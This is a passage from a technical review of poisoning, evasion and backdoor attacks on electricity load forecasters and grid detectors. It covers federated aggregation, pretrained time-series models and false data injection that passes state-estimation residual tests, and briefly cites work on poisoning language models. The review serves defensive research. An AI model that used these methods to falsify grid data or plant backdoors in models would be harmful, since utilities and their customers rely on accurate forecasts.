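When a meter is falsified, forecasts are scored against its false readings, so a forecast that looks more accurate can be further from the true load. A utility that tunes its model to recent accuracy will keep choosing the version that follows the meter most closely. The repair by Zhou and colleagues would have the same problem if it took the actual load from this meter, since it would favour the reconstruction closest to the false reading. A forecaster pretrained on other people's data would not have learned from the poisoned history,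 but it would still use the last few weeks of readings from the same meter.

Outside evidence of the drift is not hard to find for a whole grid, because power station output has to equal the load plus line losses. A meter on one district is harder to check this way, because losses of a few percent are normal and nobody measures them exactly.

Operations can also reveal a drift. If the meter drifted downwards instead, the forecast would fall further below the true load each week. With a 3 percent reserve, as in the grids that Chen and colleagues simulated, the stations started the day before would no longer cover the load from week 34 on. Long before that, operators would be using part of the reserve every day, even though the records showed accurate forecasts. An upward drift wastes money and is probably easier to tolerate for a long time.

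Forecasters can also use load data to check weather data. Sobhani (2017), in *A load-based temperature prediction model for anomaly detection*, predicted temperature from load, so that temperature records inconsistent with electricity use stand out. The method suits past temperature records better than forecasts, because future load isn't known yet. A mismatch alone also doesn't show whether the temperature or the load data are wrong.

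### Gaps in the research up to 2024

Besides the shortage of poisoning studies, Agah and colleagues noticed in 2024 that fewer of the poisoning papers than of the evasion papers proposed new defences. The defence they call most effective is adversarial training, in which the developer adds the most damaging small changes to the training data and fits the model to do well in spite of them:

min over θ, max over δ, of L(θ, x + δ, y)

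This method suits false temperatures supplied on the day of the forecast, because the developer knows the true loads y and can teach the model not to overreact to a one-degree change in temperature. It does little for the drifting meter, because y itself is false and the model would learn to predict the false value more reliably.

Later work on poisoning includes the 2026 comparison by Ozbek and colleagues, which covered detectors at a water plant rather than load forecasters.

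Agah and colleagues also questioned the assumption that training happens in one secure place, and planned to study systems with many separate participants. Because customers are reluctant to share their meter readings, some utilities may prefer federated learning, in which customers or local operators keep their own data and send only model updates. One false participant then has less influence, but there are more places to attack. *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting* (Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues, December 2024) addressed this problem.

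## Smart meters and federated learning: when only some sources are false

Hundreds of household smart meters record the effects of the same weather and holidays, so a utility can compare their readings to detect false ones. It can't do this with a single meter that serves a whole district. An attacker usually controls only some of the household meters, and the accurate readings from the majority can limit the damage, but only if the utility combines the readings so that a few cannot dominate the result.

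### A detector for 200 meters

Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a detector that looks for falsified readings across 200 smart meters. For each day, the detector calculates a ratio:

Q = Σ HM(t) / Σ AM(t), summed over the 24 hours t

AM is the arithmetic mean of the readings. HM is the harmonic mean, the number of readings divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so small readings pull it down strongly. The following example leaves out a transformation that the researchers apply first. Two homes using 1 and 3 kilowatts have an arithmetic mean of 2, a harmonic mean of 1.5 and an HM/AM ratio of 0.75. If hot weather doubles both homes' use, the ratio is still 0.75. If someone makes the first meter read 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio falls to 0.49.

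The detector compares each day's ratio with the average for that date in the training years and allows a margin on either side. The day's residual is the amount by which the ratio falls outside that margin. The detector adds up the residuals over a sliding window of days and raises an alarm if the total goes above an upper threshold or below a lower one. It learns both thresholds from the totals in its training data.

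The researchers trained the detector on real readings from 2014 and 2015, then tuned and tested it on those from 2016. Their simulated attacker falsified 20 to 70 percent of the meters from April to June 2014, by an average of 50 to 300 watts each. Falsely low readings reduced the ratio, so the detector learned a lower threshold that was too low. The upper threshold also rose, which the researchers hadn't expected.

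An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the honest ratio is 0.80 in both springs, the margin is 0.02, and the false readings lower the 2014 ratio to 0.70. The two-year average is then 0.75. The poisoned year lies 0.03 a day below the margin around that average and the honest year lies 0.03 a day above it, so the detector learns to tolerate large totals in both directions. It can then miss readings that are too high as well as too low. With five years of training data, the average would fall only to 0.78. The honest years would stay just within the margin, and only the lower threshold would move.

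### Thresholds that resist false totals

Learning a threshold here means fitting a single number to the training totals, so the loss function decides how much a false total can move it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared squared and absolute errors with two losses from robust statistics. The Huber loss treats small errors like squared errors and large ones like absolute errors. With the Cauchy loss, a point's pull on the threshold is

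β²s / (β² + s²)

where s is its distance from the threshold and β is a scale that the user sets. The pull shrinks again once s exceeds β. With β = 1, a total 10 units away pulls with a force of 10 under squared errors, 1 under Huber and about 0.1 under Cauchy.

They measured harm as the revenue a utility would lose to later false readings that the detector missed. At their price of 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, an undetected attack that takes 100 watts off the readings of 60 percent of the meters costs about $35 a day, or $3,100 over 90 days. In all their comparisons, this cost was at least as low with the Cauchy loss as with the other loss functions. The ranking was the same when the simulated intruder had access to the utility's servers and changed between 4 and 40 stored totals. The study presents the costs as curves for selected attacks, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the saving.

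The drawback was more false alarms. To reduce them, the researchers weighted errors above and below the threshold differently in some of the versions in the next table.

| Loss function | Days between false alarms, clean training data | The same, after false meter readings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, weighted | 364 | 365 |
| Absolute error, weighted | 364 | 334 |
| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 |
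| Huber, unweighted | 46 | 253 |
| Cauchy, weighted | 46 | 115 |
| Cauchy, unweighted | 46 | 104 |

A figure of 364 means at most about one false alarm a year, while 46 means eight. The unweighted Cauchy version limited losses best but raised the most false alarms. Its false alarms became rarer after poisoning, presumably because the false readings had widened its thresholds too. The researchers point out that poisoning is rare, so a utility has to weigh the extra false alarms against protection it may never need.

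They chose the β that gave the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks on data from the first three months of 2016. To do the same, a utility would need a period in which it knew which readings were genuine.

### How participants train a shared forecast

The utility in that study could inspect every reading. In federated learning, it sees only what each participant's computer has learned from the readings. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, describe the usual procedure:

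1. A central server sends the same forecasting model to every participant, such as the energy management system of a building.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own load history, which changes the parameters slightly.
3. The participants send their new parameters to the server and keep their readings.
4. The server averages the parameters, w = (1/N) Σ wᵢ, where N is the number of participants and wᵢ is what participant i sent.
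5. The server sends the averaged model back, and the next round begins.

Sievers and colleagues used three rounds, because more brought no improvement.

False readings in one building therefore reach every other building through step 4. Let the honest value of some parameter be 0 and its present value in the shared model be w. In each round, training moves an honest participant's copy a fraction a of the way back to 0, while a share f of the participants is false and returns w + c. The new average is

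(1 − f)(1 − a)w + f(w + c)

which stops changing at w = fc / (a(1 − f)). With f = 0.2 and a = 1 this is 0.25c, the same as the limit vr/(1 − v) for a poisoned mean with the radius r replaced by c. If honest training gets only halfway back in each round, the limit doubles to 0.5c. The important difference is that the network detector rejected points outside its radius, whereas plain averaging sets no limit on c. A single participant among a thousand can make up for a tiny share with a huge update.

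The server never receives the readings, so it can't run range checks on them and has to check the updates instead. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks, a term that can include evasion as well as poisoning, harmed federated detectors more than centrally trained ones.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The median is the middle value after sorting, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of values. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. A server that uses one of these rules normally applies it to each model parameter separately.

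Suppose one parameter is a home's extra demand, in watts, for each degree above 25°C. Eight honest homes send 170, 180, 190, 200, 200, 210, 220 and 230. Two false participants also send values, and the trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest of the ten values.

| Rule | Honest homes only | Two false values of 1,000 | Two false values of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 360 | 206 |
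| Median | 200 | 205 | 205 |
| Trimmed mean | 200 | 208 | 208 |

The false values of 1,000 raise the mean by 80 percent and the median by 2.5 percent. If they were 100,000, the median and trimmed mean would stay at 205 and 208. With three false participants, however, trimming would leave one of their values in the average.

False values of 230 affect all three rules. They match an honest home's value, so none of the rules can identify them as false. The trimmed mean drops two values of 230, but it also drops the honest 170 and 180, and its result is still too high and slightly further off than the plain mean.

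An error of 3 or 4 percent is small because these homes are so alike. When honest participants differ more, false values can shift the result further. If the eight honest values were instead 0, 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 350 and 500, because some homes have no air conditioning and others have a lot, their mean would still be 200. Two false values of 500 would raise the mean to 260 and the trimmed mean to 258. The median would rise from 175 to 225, nearly the same percentage increase as the mean.

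A real model has thousands of parameters. Zhang and Sikdar (2025) warn in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* that false updates can stay within the accepted range for each parameter and still do harm in combination.

### Votes and clusters

Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, tested a defence in which participants send only the direction, up or down, in which each model parameter should change. If the server follows the majority, a huge update counts no more than a small one. Two false votes among ten can't overturn an honest majority of six to two, but they can turn five to three into a tie. False votes therefore have the most influence on parameters about which honest homes disagree.

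Clustering compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Agah and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Qureshi and colleagues, who assumed that some participants in a federated load forecaster sent poisoned parameters and used spectral clustering to detect them. This method treats the updates as points in a network and links similar updates more strongly. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of those links to divide the network where the links are weakest. In the example with two values of 1,000, the eight honest homes have strong links to each other and almost none to the two false ones, so the method separates the two groups.

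According to Sievers and colleagues, Qureshi's group found that even simple attacks, such as adding noise or reversing the sign of an update, made the forecasts much less accurate. The clustering made the forecaster significantly more robust, and it can detect an unusual combination of parameters that a separate median for each parameter would miss. But a split shows only that two groups differ, and the server still has to assume that the smaller group is false.

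### One false building in every pair

Sievers and colleagues tested other defences on 20 households from an Australian dataset with half-hourly readings. They forecast load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar). In the main tests, they paired the buildings, trained a shared model for each pair, and falsified the energy history of one building in each pair. They added either random noise or changes generated by a neural network to maximise forecast errors.

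One of the two participants in each pair was false, so this was a stress test. Using the median instead of the mean would not have helped, because the median of two values is their mean. The defences were groups of five instead of two, lower weights for updates that did badly on validation data, and retraining, in which each honest building refits the shared model to its own history. The table gives the change in the honest buildings' error under the strongest designed changes, compared with an unattacked shared model.

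| Defence | Load | Solar output | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +27% |
| Groups of five | +1% | +35% | +9% |
| Weighting | +4% | +2% | +4% |
| Retraining | −11% | −2% | −13% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −18% |

Solar forecasts were damaged most. The researchers suggest this is because solar panels behave alike from house to house, so a pattern that distorts one forecast also distorts the others. Moving from pairs to groups of five reduced the share of false sources from 50 to 20 percent and removed nearly all the damage to load forecasts.

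Weighting worked much less well against random noise, which still left errors 17 percent above normal for load and solar output and 23 percent above normal for net demand. The method also depends on validation data that the attacker hasn't falsified. If that data came from a drifting meter, the method would give more weight to updates that match the drift.

The negative figures for retraining need careful interpretation, because refitting a shared model to one house's own data would probably improve its forecasts even without an attack, and the comparison model was not refitted. Retraining also protects honest customers only from a neighbour's false data, because a customer whose own meter drifts would refit the model to the drift.

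The changes in the table were large and could reach 0.9 on the study's normalized scale, nearly eight times the typical error of a clean load forecast. When the limit was 0.3, the designed changes still raised the load error by 20 percent, and random noise raised it by 4 percent. The changes didn't grow gradually over months, so the study measures the effect of falsifying a share of the data better than the effect of slow poisoning.

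The researchers also tried a backdoor, a form of poisoning that spoils predictions only under a chosen condition. They falsified only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. The strongest designed changes raised the honest buildings' load error by 9 percent in that window and by 2 percent at other times. A utility that checked only the daily average could easily mistake this for ordinary variation. The solar backdoor was easier to notice because it raised error by 48 percent inside the window and 25 percent outside it.

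Weighting didn't help against the load backdoor, probably because a false update that does well for 22 hours a day still gets a good validation score. In the tests of defences, the error in the two-hour window was 10 percent above normal without weighting and 13 percent above with it. Retraining brought the error slightly below normal.

### Unusual but honest customers

Households differ for legitimate reasons, and a rule that ignores extreme values can't distinguish a false participant from a bakery that runs its ovens at night. In the example with varied homes, the median was 175 watts per degree before anyone cheated, while the true mean was 200. A utility that multiplied the median by eight homes would expect 1,400 watts of extra demand per degree and get 1,600. This underestimate comes from the homes with the most air conditioning, which matter most on a hot day.

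For the home that uses 500 watts per degree, the choice of rule makes little difference, because most of the error comes from using a shared model at all. On a day 10 degrees above the 25-degree mark, a shared model based on the median underestimates the home's extra demand by 3.25 kilowatts, and one based on the mean underestimates it by 3 kilowatts.

Some rules discard honest updates even when nobody attacks. Zhang and Sikdar propose one that drops the largest and smallest updates, by overall size, in every round. They reasonably argue that very small updates often come from devices with too little data or failed training. But the largest may come from a customer whose demand really has changed.

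This is a problem for any utility trying to follow concept drift, because new equipment reaches a few homes first and takes years to spread. Suppose ten homes each use 200 watts more for every degree of cold, and a heat pump raises this to 600. When three homes have heat pumps, the mean is 320 but the median is still 200, so a forecast based on the median underestimates the extra demand by 38 percent. When six have them, the mean is 440 and the median is 600, so the forecast overestimates it by 36 percent.

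One approach is to group similar customers and combine updates within each group, so that a heat-pump home looks normal among other heat-pump homes. Sievers and colleagues note that tight groups isolate false participants better but leave each customer with fewer others to learn from, while loose groups admit more customers who are unusual or false. Tight groups are also more vulnerable if an attacker can get into one, because two false participants make up half of a group of four but only a fifth of a group of ten.

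The bakery could also retrain the shared model to suit its own ovens. The improvement of 11 to 13 percent for load and net demand suggests that even fairly similar homes differ enough to benefit. The utility would then have to forecast total demand by adding up the customers' own forecasts, because the shared model would still underestimate demand from unusual customers. A milder loss function such as Huber would partly help, because it caps the influence of distant values, whereas Cauchy reduces it almost to zero.

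The experiment by Sievers and colleagues provides little evidence of how well these responses would work for very unusual customers. Its households were similar in structure, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so the results probably understate the harm to such customers. A register of installed heat pumps would be a safer basis for grouping customers than the similarity of their updates, because a false participant can imitate an update more easily than an installation.

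## Pretrained time-series models in energy forecasting

A utility can also avoid training on local data. A time-series foundation model is a forecasting model that its developer has pretrained on a large collection of series and that a user can apply to a new series with little or no further training. Forecasting with no further training is called zero-shot forecasting.

The user gives the model a window of recent readings, called the context. The model cuts the context into short patches (for example, 32 readings each) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A neural network combines these lists and outputs a forecast, usually with a range around it. During pretraining, the developer often hides parts of the series and adjusts the network's parameters until the network fills the gaps well. In zero-shot use, the parameters stay frozen, so the model gets all information specific to one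 town's demand from the context and from covariates, which are extra inputs such as weather forecasts and holidays.

### Accuracy on energy data

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compares six pretrained time-series models with random forests and XGBoost, two methods widely used in energy forecasting that combine many decision trees. The tests covered 54 energy series, mostly European and mostly at 15-minute intervals. The tree-based models were trained and tuned separately on each series' history, while the pretrained models were used zero-shot and received only a window of between 672 and 8,000 readings. All the models forecast one to three days ahead.

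The error measure divides the root mean square error by the average size of the readings:

NRMSE = √(mean of (y − ŷ)²) / mean of |y|

An NRMSE of 0.05 is therefore an error of roughly 5 percent of the usual level. The table gives medians.

| Model | All series | National and industrial load | Household load | Wind and solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.472 | 0.038 | 0.791 | 0.347 |
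| TiRex-2 with covariates | 0.474 | 0.058 | 0.795 | 0.334 |
| Chronos-2, window only | 0.573 | 0.041 | 0.785 | 0.562 |
| XGBoost | 0.611 | 0.063 | 0.985 | 0.508 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | 0.644 | 0.052 | 0.783 | 0.596 |
| Random forest | 0.696 | 0.108 | 1.00 | 0.603 |

The pretrained models did best overall, but their lead varied a lot. For household load, the version of XGBoost that predicts all steps at once did as well as any of them. For wind and solar, most of the advantage came from the weather forecasts, since Chronos-2 without them was slightly worse than ordinary XGBoost. Those forecasts come from outside the utility, so an attacker can falsify them, as in the Swiss experiment.

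A pretrained model could also score well because its training data included the test data. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their 54 series in the pretraining sources that developers have disclosed, but they can't rule out that undisclosed sources include some. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the tree-based models, because a utility might have retrained them during the test period, which lasted about 47 days at 15-minute intervals, and the researchers didn't.

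### Frozen parameters and a moving window

False local readings can't change a model whose parameters are frozen, so they can't slowly poison it in the strict sense. But they still fill the model's input window. This is evasion, however long it continues, and it can distort the forecast just as slow poisoning does.

In the benchmark, accuracy stopped improving once the window held about 2,000 readings, or three weeks. With a window that short, the drifting meter from the load-forecasting example would be even harder to notice. In week 52, a model that carried forward the average of the last three weekly readings would be 50 megawatts too high, but would look only 2 megawatts too low against the meter's own reading. A model that continued the trend would appear to have no error.

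The damage does at least disappear three weeks after a technician repairs the meter, when the window again contains only true readings. A regression fitted to two years of readings would still use some of the false ones almost two years later, unless somebody removed them. However, an intruder who controls the meter for three weeks can falsify the entire window but only about 3 percent of a two-year training history. The mean that phases out old data has the same advantage and weakness.

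A frozen foundation model is also a poor substitute for a fixed baseline like the one Enedis used in 2020, because it takes the level of demand from the current input window, which shifts along with the data. For a fixed baseline, the utility would have to keep an old window as well as the old parameters, and compare today's readings with a forecast based on, say, the same weeks of an earlier year.

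Obermeier and colleagues expect the window to absorb genuine changes in demand, so that utilities can often avoid retraining, but did not test this systematically. If the window does absorb genuine drift, it will probably also absorb false drift of the same size and speed.

There is very little direct evidence on how gradual data poisoning affects pretrained forecasters. The closest studies either alter the readings in a single window or plant patterns in a training set. None reports an experiment that falsifies a meter's readings a little more each week and tracks a pretrained forecaster for months.

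### Small changes to the input

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested evasion on six models with frozen parameters. They used eight datasets, including electricity and solar data, and windows of 128 readings. The attacker could change a share r of the readings, normally the most recent ones, each by no more than

ε · var(x)

where var(x) is the variance of the window. The researchers averaged their main results over values of r and ε from 0.25 to 1.

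They measured harm as the increase in error relative to the error on clean data:

RED = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

A RED of 1 means the error doubled. In the table, "full access" means the attacker could use the model's parameters to calculate the most damaging change, and "queries only" means the attacker could only submit windows and observe the forecasts.

| Model | Electricity, full access | Electricity, queries only | Solar, full access | Solar, queries only |
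|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.64 |

TimesFM, a Google model, was by far the most vulnerable. With full access, the attack made its solar forecasts about 50 times worse. TabPFN-TS was also sensitive, and the researchers suggest this is because its underlying model wasn't originally trained to forecast time series. UniTS was robust in both kinds of test, which they attribute to its pretraining on several tasks at once.

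Some of the low figures may understate the models' vulnerability. TimeMoE did worse in the queries-only test than in the full-access test on all eight datasets, although an attacker with full access should be able to do at least as much harm. The full-access attack follows the network's gradients, which Zhang and colleagues think TimeMoE's design may disrupt, so a better attack might do more damage. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no full-access figures because they convert readings into discrete values, which makes gradients hard to use.

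The changes weren't always small. For a series scaled to a variance of 1, at the upper limit the attacker can move every reading by one standard deviation, which a utility would probably notice in national load. For a series on another scale, the limit depends on the units, because variance is in squared units.

Longer windows made clean forecasts more accurate but attacks more harmful. When an attacker with full access could change half the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold. This may be partly because the attacker could then change 256 readings instead of 64. The benchmark's recommended window is 2,000 readings, about four times as long as the 512-reading window.

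Larger models were generally more vulnerable to an attacker with full access, though the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million one. When the attacker could only query the model, size made no consistent difference. The most recent readings usually influenced the forecast most, and on a slowly drifting meter those readings also have the largest errors.

Zhang and colleagues could also steer forecasts towards a shape chosen in advance. Scaling or shifting a whole forecast was easier than changing a few steps of it. One of their target shapes was a steady drift from the start to the end of a single forecast, not over months of operation.

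These tests did not include Chronos-2 or TiRex-2, which led the energy benchmark, so their robustness is still unknown. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a small conventional network, raising its error by up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10 percent of time steps.

### Comparing forecasts from shortened windows

Many utilities would use a pretrained model as a paid service and couldn't retrain it to resist such attacks. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a check that doesn't require changing the model. It relies on these models' ability to accept input windows of different lengths.

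The check splits a window of 480 hourly readings into two shorter ones, for example by putting the odd-numbered readings in one and the even-numbered readings in the other. The model makes a forecast from each, and the check calculates the correlation between the two forecasts. False readings that an attacker has tuned to work together across the full window usually no longer do so in half of it, so the forecasts disagree. If the correlation falls below a threshold, the check rejects the window. The researchers set the threshold using only clean data, so the check needs no examples of attacks.

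They tested it on three datasets: oil temperatures in electrical transformers in China, electricity consumption in northern Illinois, and electricity consumption in Romania. The forecasters were TimesFM, the commercial model TimeGPT, and TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to numerical series. Without a defense, the attacks substantially increased forecast error. On the Romanian data, for example, TimeGPT's mean absolute error rose from 0.154 to 0.423. The table gives the range of results across the datasets and, for TimeGPT, across three ways of shortening the window.

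| Forecaster | Clean windows wrongly rejected | False windows wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9% | 0–1.9% |

These are good results, but some of the test sets were small. The transformer data for TimeGPT had only 66 clean windows in the test half, so each wrong rejection adds 1.5 percentage points to the false rejection rate. At a false rejection rate of 3.9 percent, a utility that issues a forecast every hour would also get nearly one false alarm a day.

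The check worked about as well against attackers with full access to TimesFM and against one who altered only 40 percent of the readings. Ma and colleagues argue that a defender can randomly choose how to shorten the window, so an attacker can't plan for it. A harder test would use an attacker who makes the forecasts agree under many ways of shortening the window.

A slow drift would probably pass this check without any such effort. If a meter reads 50 megawatts too high all week, the odd and even readings are both 50 megawatts too high, and the forecasts from them should still agree. Correlation also ignores level, so adding 50 megawatts to both forecasts does not change it. Ma and colleagues add that the threshold can change during operation as new data arrive. That would help with genuine drift, but it would also let a patient attacker poison the threshold, as with the thresholds of the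 smart-meter detector.

### Repairing a rejected window

An operator who rejects a window of readings still needs a forecast, so *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, including Ma, 2026) combines a detector with a program that repairs the readings. It also adds a separate tool for investigating equipment logs.

Their detector has six parts, each scoring a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, or how well the model predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part. A coordinating program combines the scores and accepts or rejects the window. The researchers trained the whole system by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

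The tests used Romanian and US regional consumption data, individual customers' electricity readings, and false windows generated by two attack programs. The best version of the detector, built around TimeLLM, had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00. Versions built around TimesFM scored only about 0.78 in two of the harder tests, and TimeGPT's own anomaly detection scored between 0.15 and 0.32. Half the test windows were false, so a program that rejected every window would score 0.67. By that standard, 0.78 looks modest and TimeGPT's tool looks useless for this purpose.

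Reinforcement learning added little over an ordinary neural network. In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, the best reinforcement-learning version scored 0.965, the neural network 0.951 and a simple majority vote 0.875.

To repair a rejected window, the program separates it into a slow trend and several layers of faster fluctuation, shrinks the fluctuations, and recombines the parts. It uses a similar clean window from the same customer's past to set how much to shrink them. If no past window is similar enough, it skips the repair and uses a simple forecast that carries recent values forward.

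| Repair method or condition | Reduction in input error | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman smoother | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| Fixed wavelet filter | 42.6% | 8.1% |
| New method | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| New method, seasonal shift | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| New method, rare events | 29.4% | 9.7% |

The new method worked worst when demand was unusual, which is also when operators most need a good forecast. During rare events, it found a close enough clean window for only 55 percent of rejected windows. Repairing the readings also helped some models more than others, reducing the forecast error caused by the attacks by 39 to 89 percent for TimeLLM but by only 9 to 45 percent for TimesFM.

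Shi and colleagues say an attacker might use gradual shifts in the data, but they test forecasting only against the two programs that falsify individual windows. Each window holds 256 hourly readings, just under 11 days, so a meter that drifts by 1 megawatt a week moves only about 1.5 megawatts within it. Even if the detector rejected such a window, the repair would keep most of the drift, because it preserves the slow trend to avoid erasing real changes in demand.

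The detector also bases later decisions on a rolling record of windows it has accepted, so an attacker could gradually shift that record. The clean windows stored for repairs stay fixed and could reveal the drift, but the program consults them only after the detector rejects a window. It would be simple to compare every accepted window with them as well, though genuine growth in demand would eventually trigger alarms too.

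The investigation tool uses a language model to search equipment logs for signs of four known types of attack. On logs from a simulated power grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks with 5 false alerts in 30 days, while a set of fixed rules found 11 with 8 false alerts. The attack type closest to this report's subject is Drift-Off, in which an intruder manipulates measurements on their way to the control centre. The tool found two of the four Drift-Off cases, and giving it worked examples of attacks did not improve this result. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and Drift-Off alters live measurements rather than a model's training.

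### Hidden triggers in training data

All the attacks so far in this section leave the forecaster's parameters unchanged. *BACKTIME* (2024) instead studied poisoning, by planting backdoors in models that forecast several related series at once. The attacker adds a few altered stretches to the training data, each containing a trigger pattern followed by a false outcome. The trained model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its input, then forecasts the false outcome.

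The poisoned stretches of data have to be rare and inconspicuous, and also work on a model that hasn't been trained yet. The study treats this as two linked optimization problems, one for the trigger and one for the training that follows, and uses a substitute model to estimate how the real one will respond. The attack worked on five real datasets.

Accuracy tests on clean data would not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model still forecasts everyday loads accurately. Slow poisoning shifts the everyday forecasts, so comparing them with readings from a trustworthy second meter would expose it.

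Later studies extended the attack. BackTime's triggers affected forecasts of 12 steps, or half a day of hourly data. *BadTime* (2025) reports an attack on forecasts of 720 steps, or a month. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) adds a delay between the trigger and its effect, which would make it harder for an investigator to connect the two. *Mind the Intention* (2026) examines how a backdoored forecast affects the operation of a local power network, but does not cover forecasters based on language models. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a backdoor-resistant method of training forecasters.

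A backdoor in a foundation model would reach the most users if it were planted in the developer's pretraining data, because every user receives the same parameters. *BadTime* describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that put triggers into pretrained time-series classifiers. The backdoors carried over when others adapted the models to new tasks, but forecasting models may behave differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a language model stays about the same as the training data grows, so a larger dataset would offer little protection by its size alone. This may not hold for electricity readings, which are a very different kind of data.

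Developers can reduce this risk by generating the pretraining data themselves. According to Obermeier and colleagues, the model underlying TabPFN-TS was trained only on synthetic data, and a version of Chronos-2 trained the same way was about as accurate as the standard one on a general benchmark. Using only synthetic data prevents attackers from poisoning the model through public datasets, but they could still tamper with the program that generates the data or with the finished model.

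Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on local data, so the utility's own readings can once again change the model's parameters. In the energy benchmark, it usually wasn't worth doing. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on one series at a time gave a median error of 0.599, while the unchanged model had a median error of 0.573 using only the window and 0.472 with covariates. The model's documentation recommends fine-tuning only for collections of roughly a hundred or more series. A utility with thousands of smart meters has enough series, but if it fine-tunes on them every month, a meter whose readings are slowly falsified can influence the model again.

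## Experiments in separating real change from manipulated data

Grid operators checked their measurements for errors long before they used machine learning. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), Liu, Ning and Reiter trace these checks back to 1970 and prove that carefully chosen false readings can pass them. Their proof shows exactly which changes a check on the readings alone cannot detect.

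### State estimation and its residual test

In the DC model, a linear approximation of how power flows, the state that the estimator calculates consists of the voltage angles at the buses, and

z = Hx + e

Here z contains the m readings, x the n unknowns and e the meter errors. The matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The estimator finds the state that fits the readings best, giving more weight to accurate meters through a matrix W:

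x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

It then raises an alarm if the residual is too large:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Engineers choose τ from the number of false alarms they will accept.

Suppose a power station at A supplies towns B and C over three identical lines, A–B, B–C and A–C. The flow on A–C must then equal the sum of the other two. The true flows are 100 megawatts on A–B, 50 on B–C and 150 on A–C. If the A–C meter reads 180, the readings disagree by 30 megawatts. The estimator spreads this over the three lines, estimates flows of 110, 60 and 170, and leaves a residual of 10 megawatts on each meter. If an intruder also raises the B–C reading from 50 to 80, the residuals are all zero because the A–C reading of 180 equals the sum of the other two, 100 and 80.

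Liu and colleagues prove this in general. Let a be the false amounts added to the readings. If a = Hc for some vector c, the estimate changes from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings match what the grid would produce in a different state. In the example, town C appears to use 260 megawatts instead of 200, and town B appears to use 20 instead of 50.

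In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable. But the attacker needs to know H, which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. The current version is normally available only in the control centre, and many of the meters are in guarded substations.

Real grids also follow nonlinear equations, called the AC model. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) points out that false data designed with the DC model are more likely to set off an alarm in an AC estimator. An attacker could avoid this by using the operator's estimate of the grid's state, which is hard to obtain.

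### A line outage that looks like an attack

The residual test, which accepted the intruder's false readings, can also reject true ones. If the A–C line fails, the meters correctly show all 250 megawatts leaving the power station on A–B, 200 continuing to town C on B–C, and 0 on A–C. An estimator that still uses the old H returns the flows from before the outage. This leaves a residual of 150 megawatts on every line, so the test rejects the readings.

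An operator who learns that a power line is out can correct the measurement matrix H, but a machine-learning detector trained on data from before the outage has no single entry to correct. Mohammadpourfard, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring cybersecurity of smart grid against data integrity attacks under concept drift*, studied this problem on a 14-bus test grid, using load data from the New York system operator. They tested attacks with and without a line outage, which they treated as abrupt concept drift. Outages made existing detectors of false data injection misclassify new readings.

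Their method analyses how the distribution of readings changes after an outage. It first identifies the critical lines to narrow down the possible outages, then reduces the number of variables and applies statistical tests. Mohammadpourfard and colleagues report that this significantly increased the accuracy of existing detectors under drift. *Identifying Concept Drift with Supervised Algorithms in Smart Grids* (Sayin, Mohammadpourfard and Sandikkaya, 2023) later reported an algorithm that detects both attacks and contingencies such as outages.

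An outage is probably much easier to recognize than slow drift. It happens suddenly, and the 14-bus grid has only 20 lines and transformers that could fail, each with its own effect on the power flows. There is no comparable list of the ways a sensor can age.

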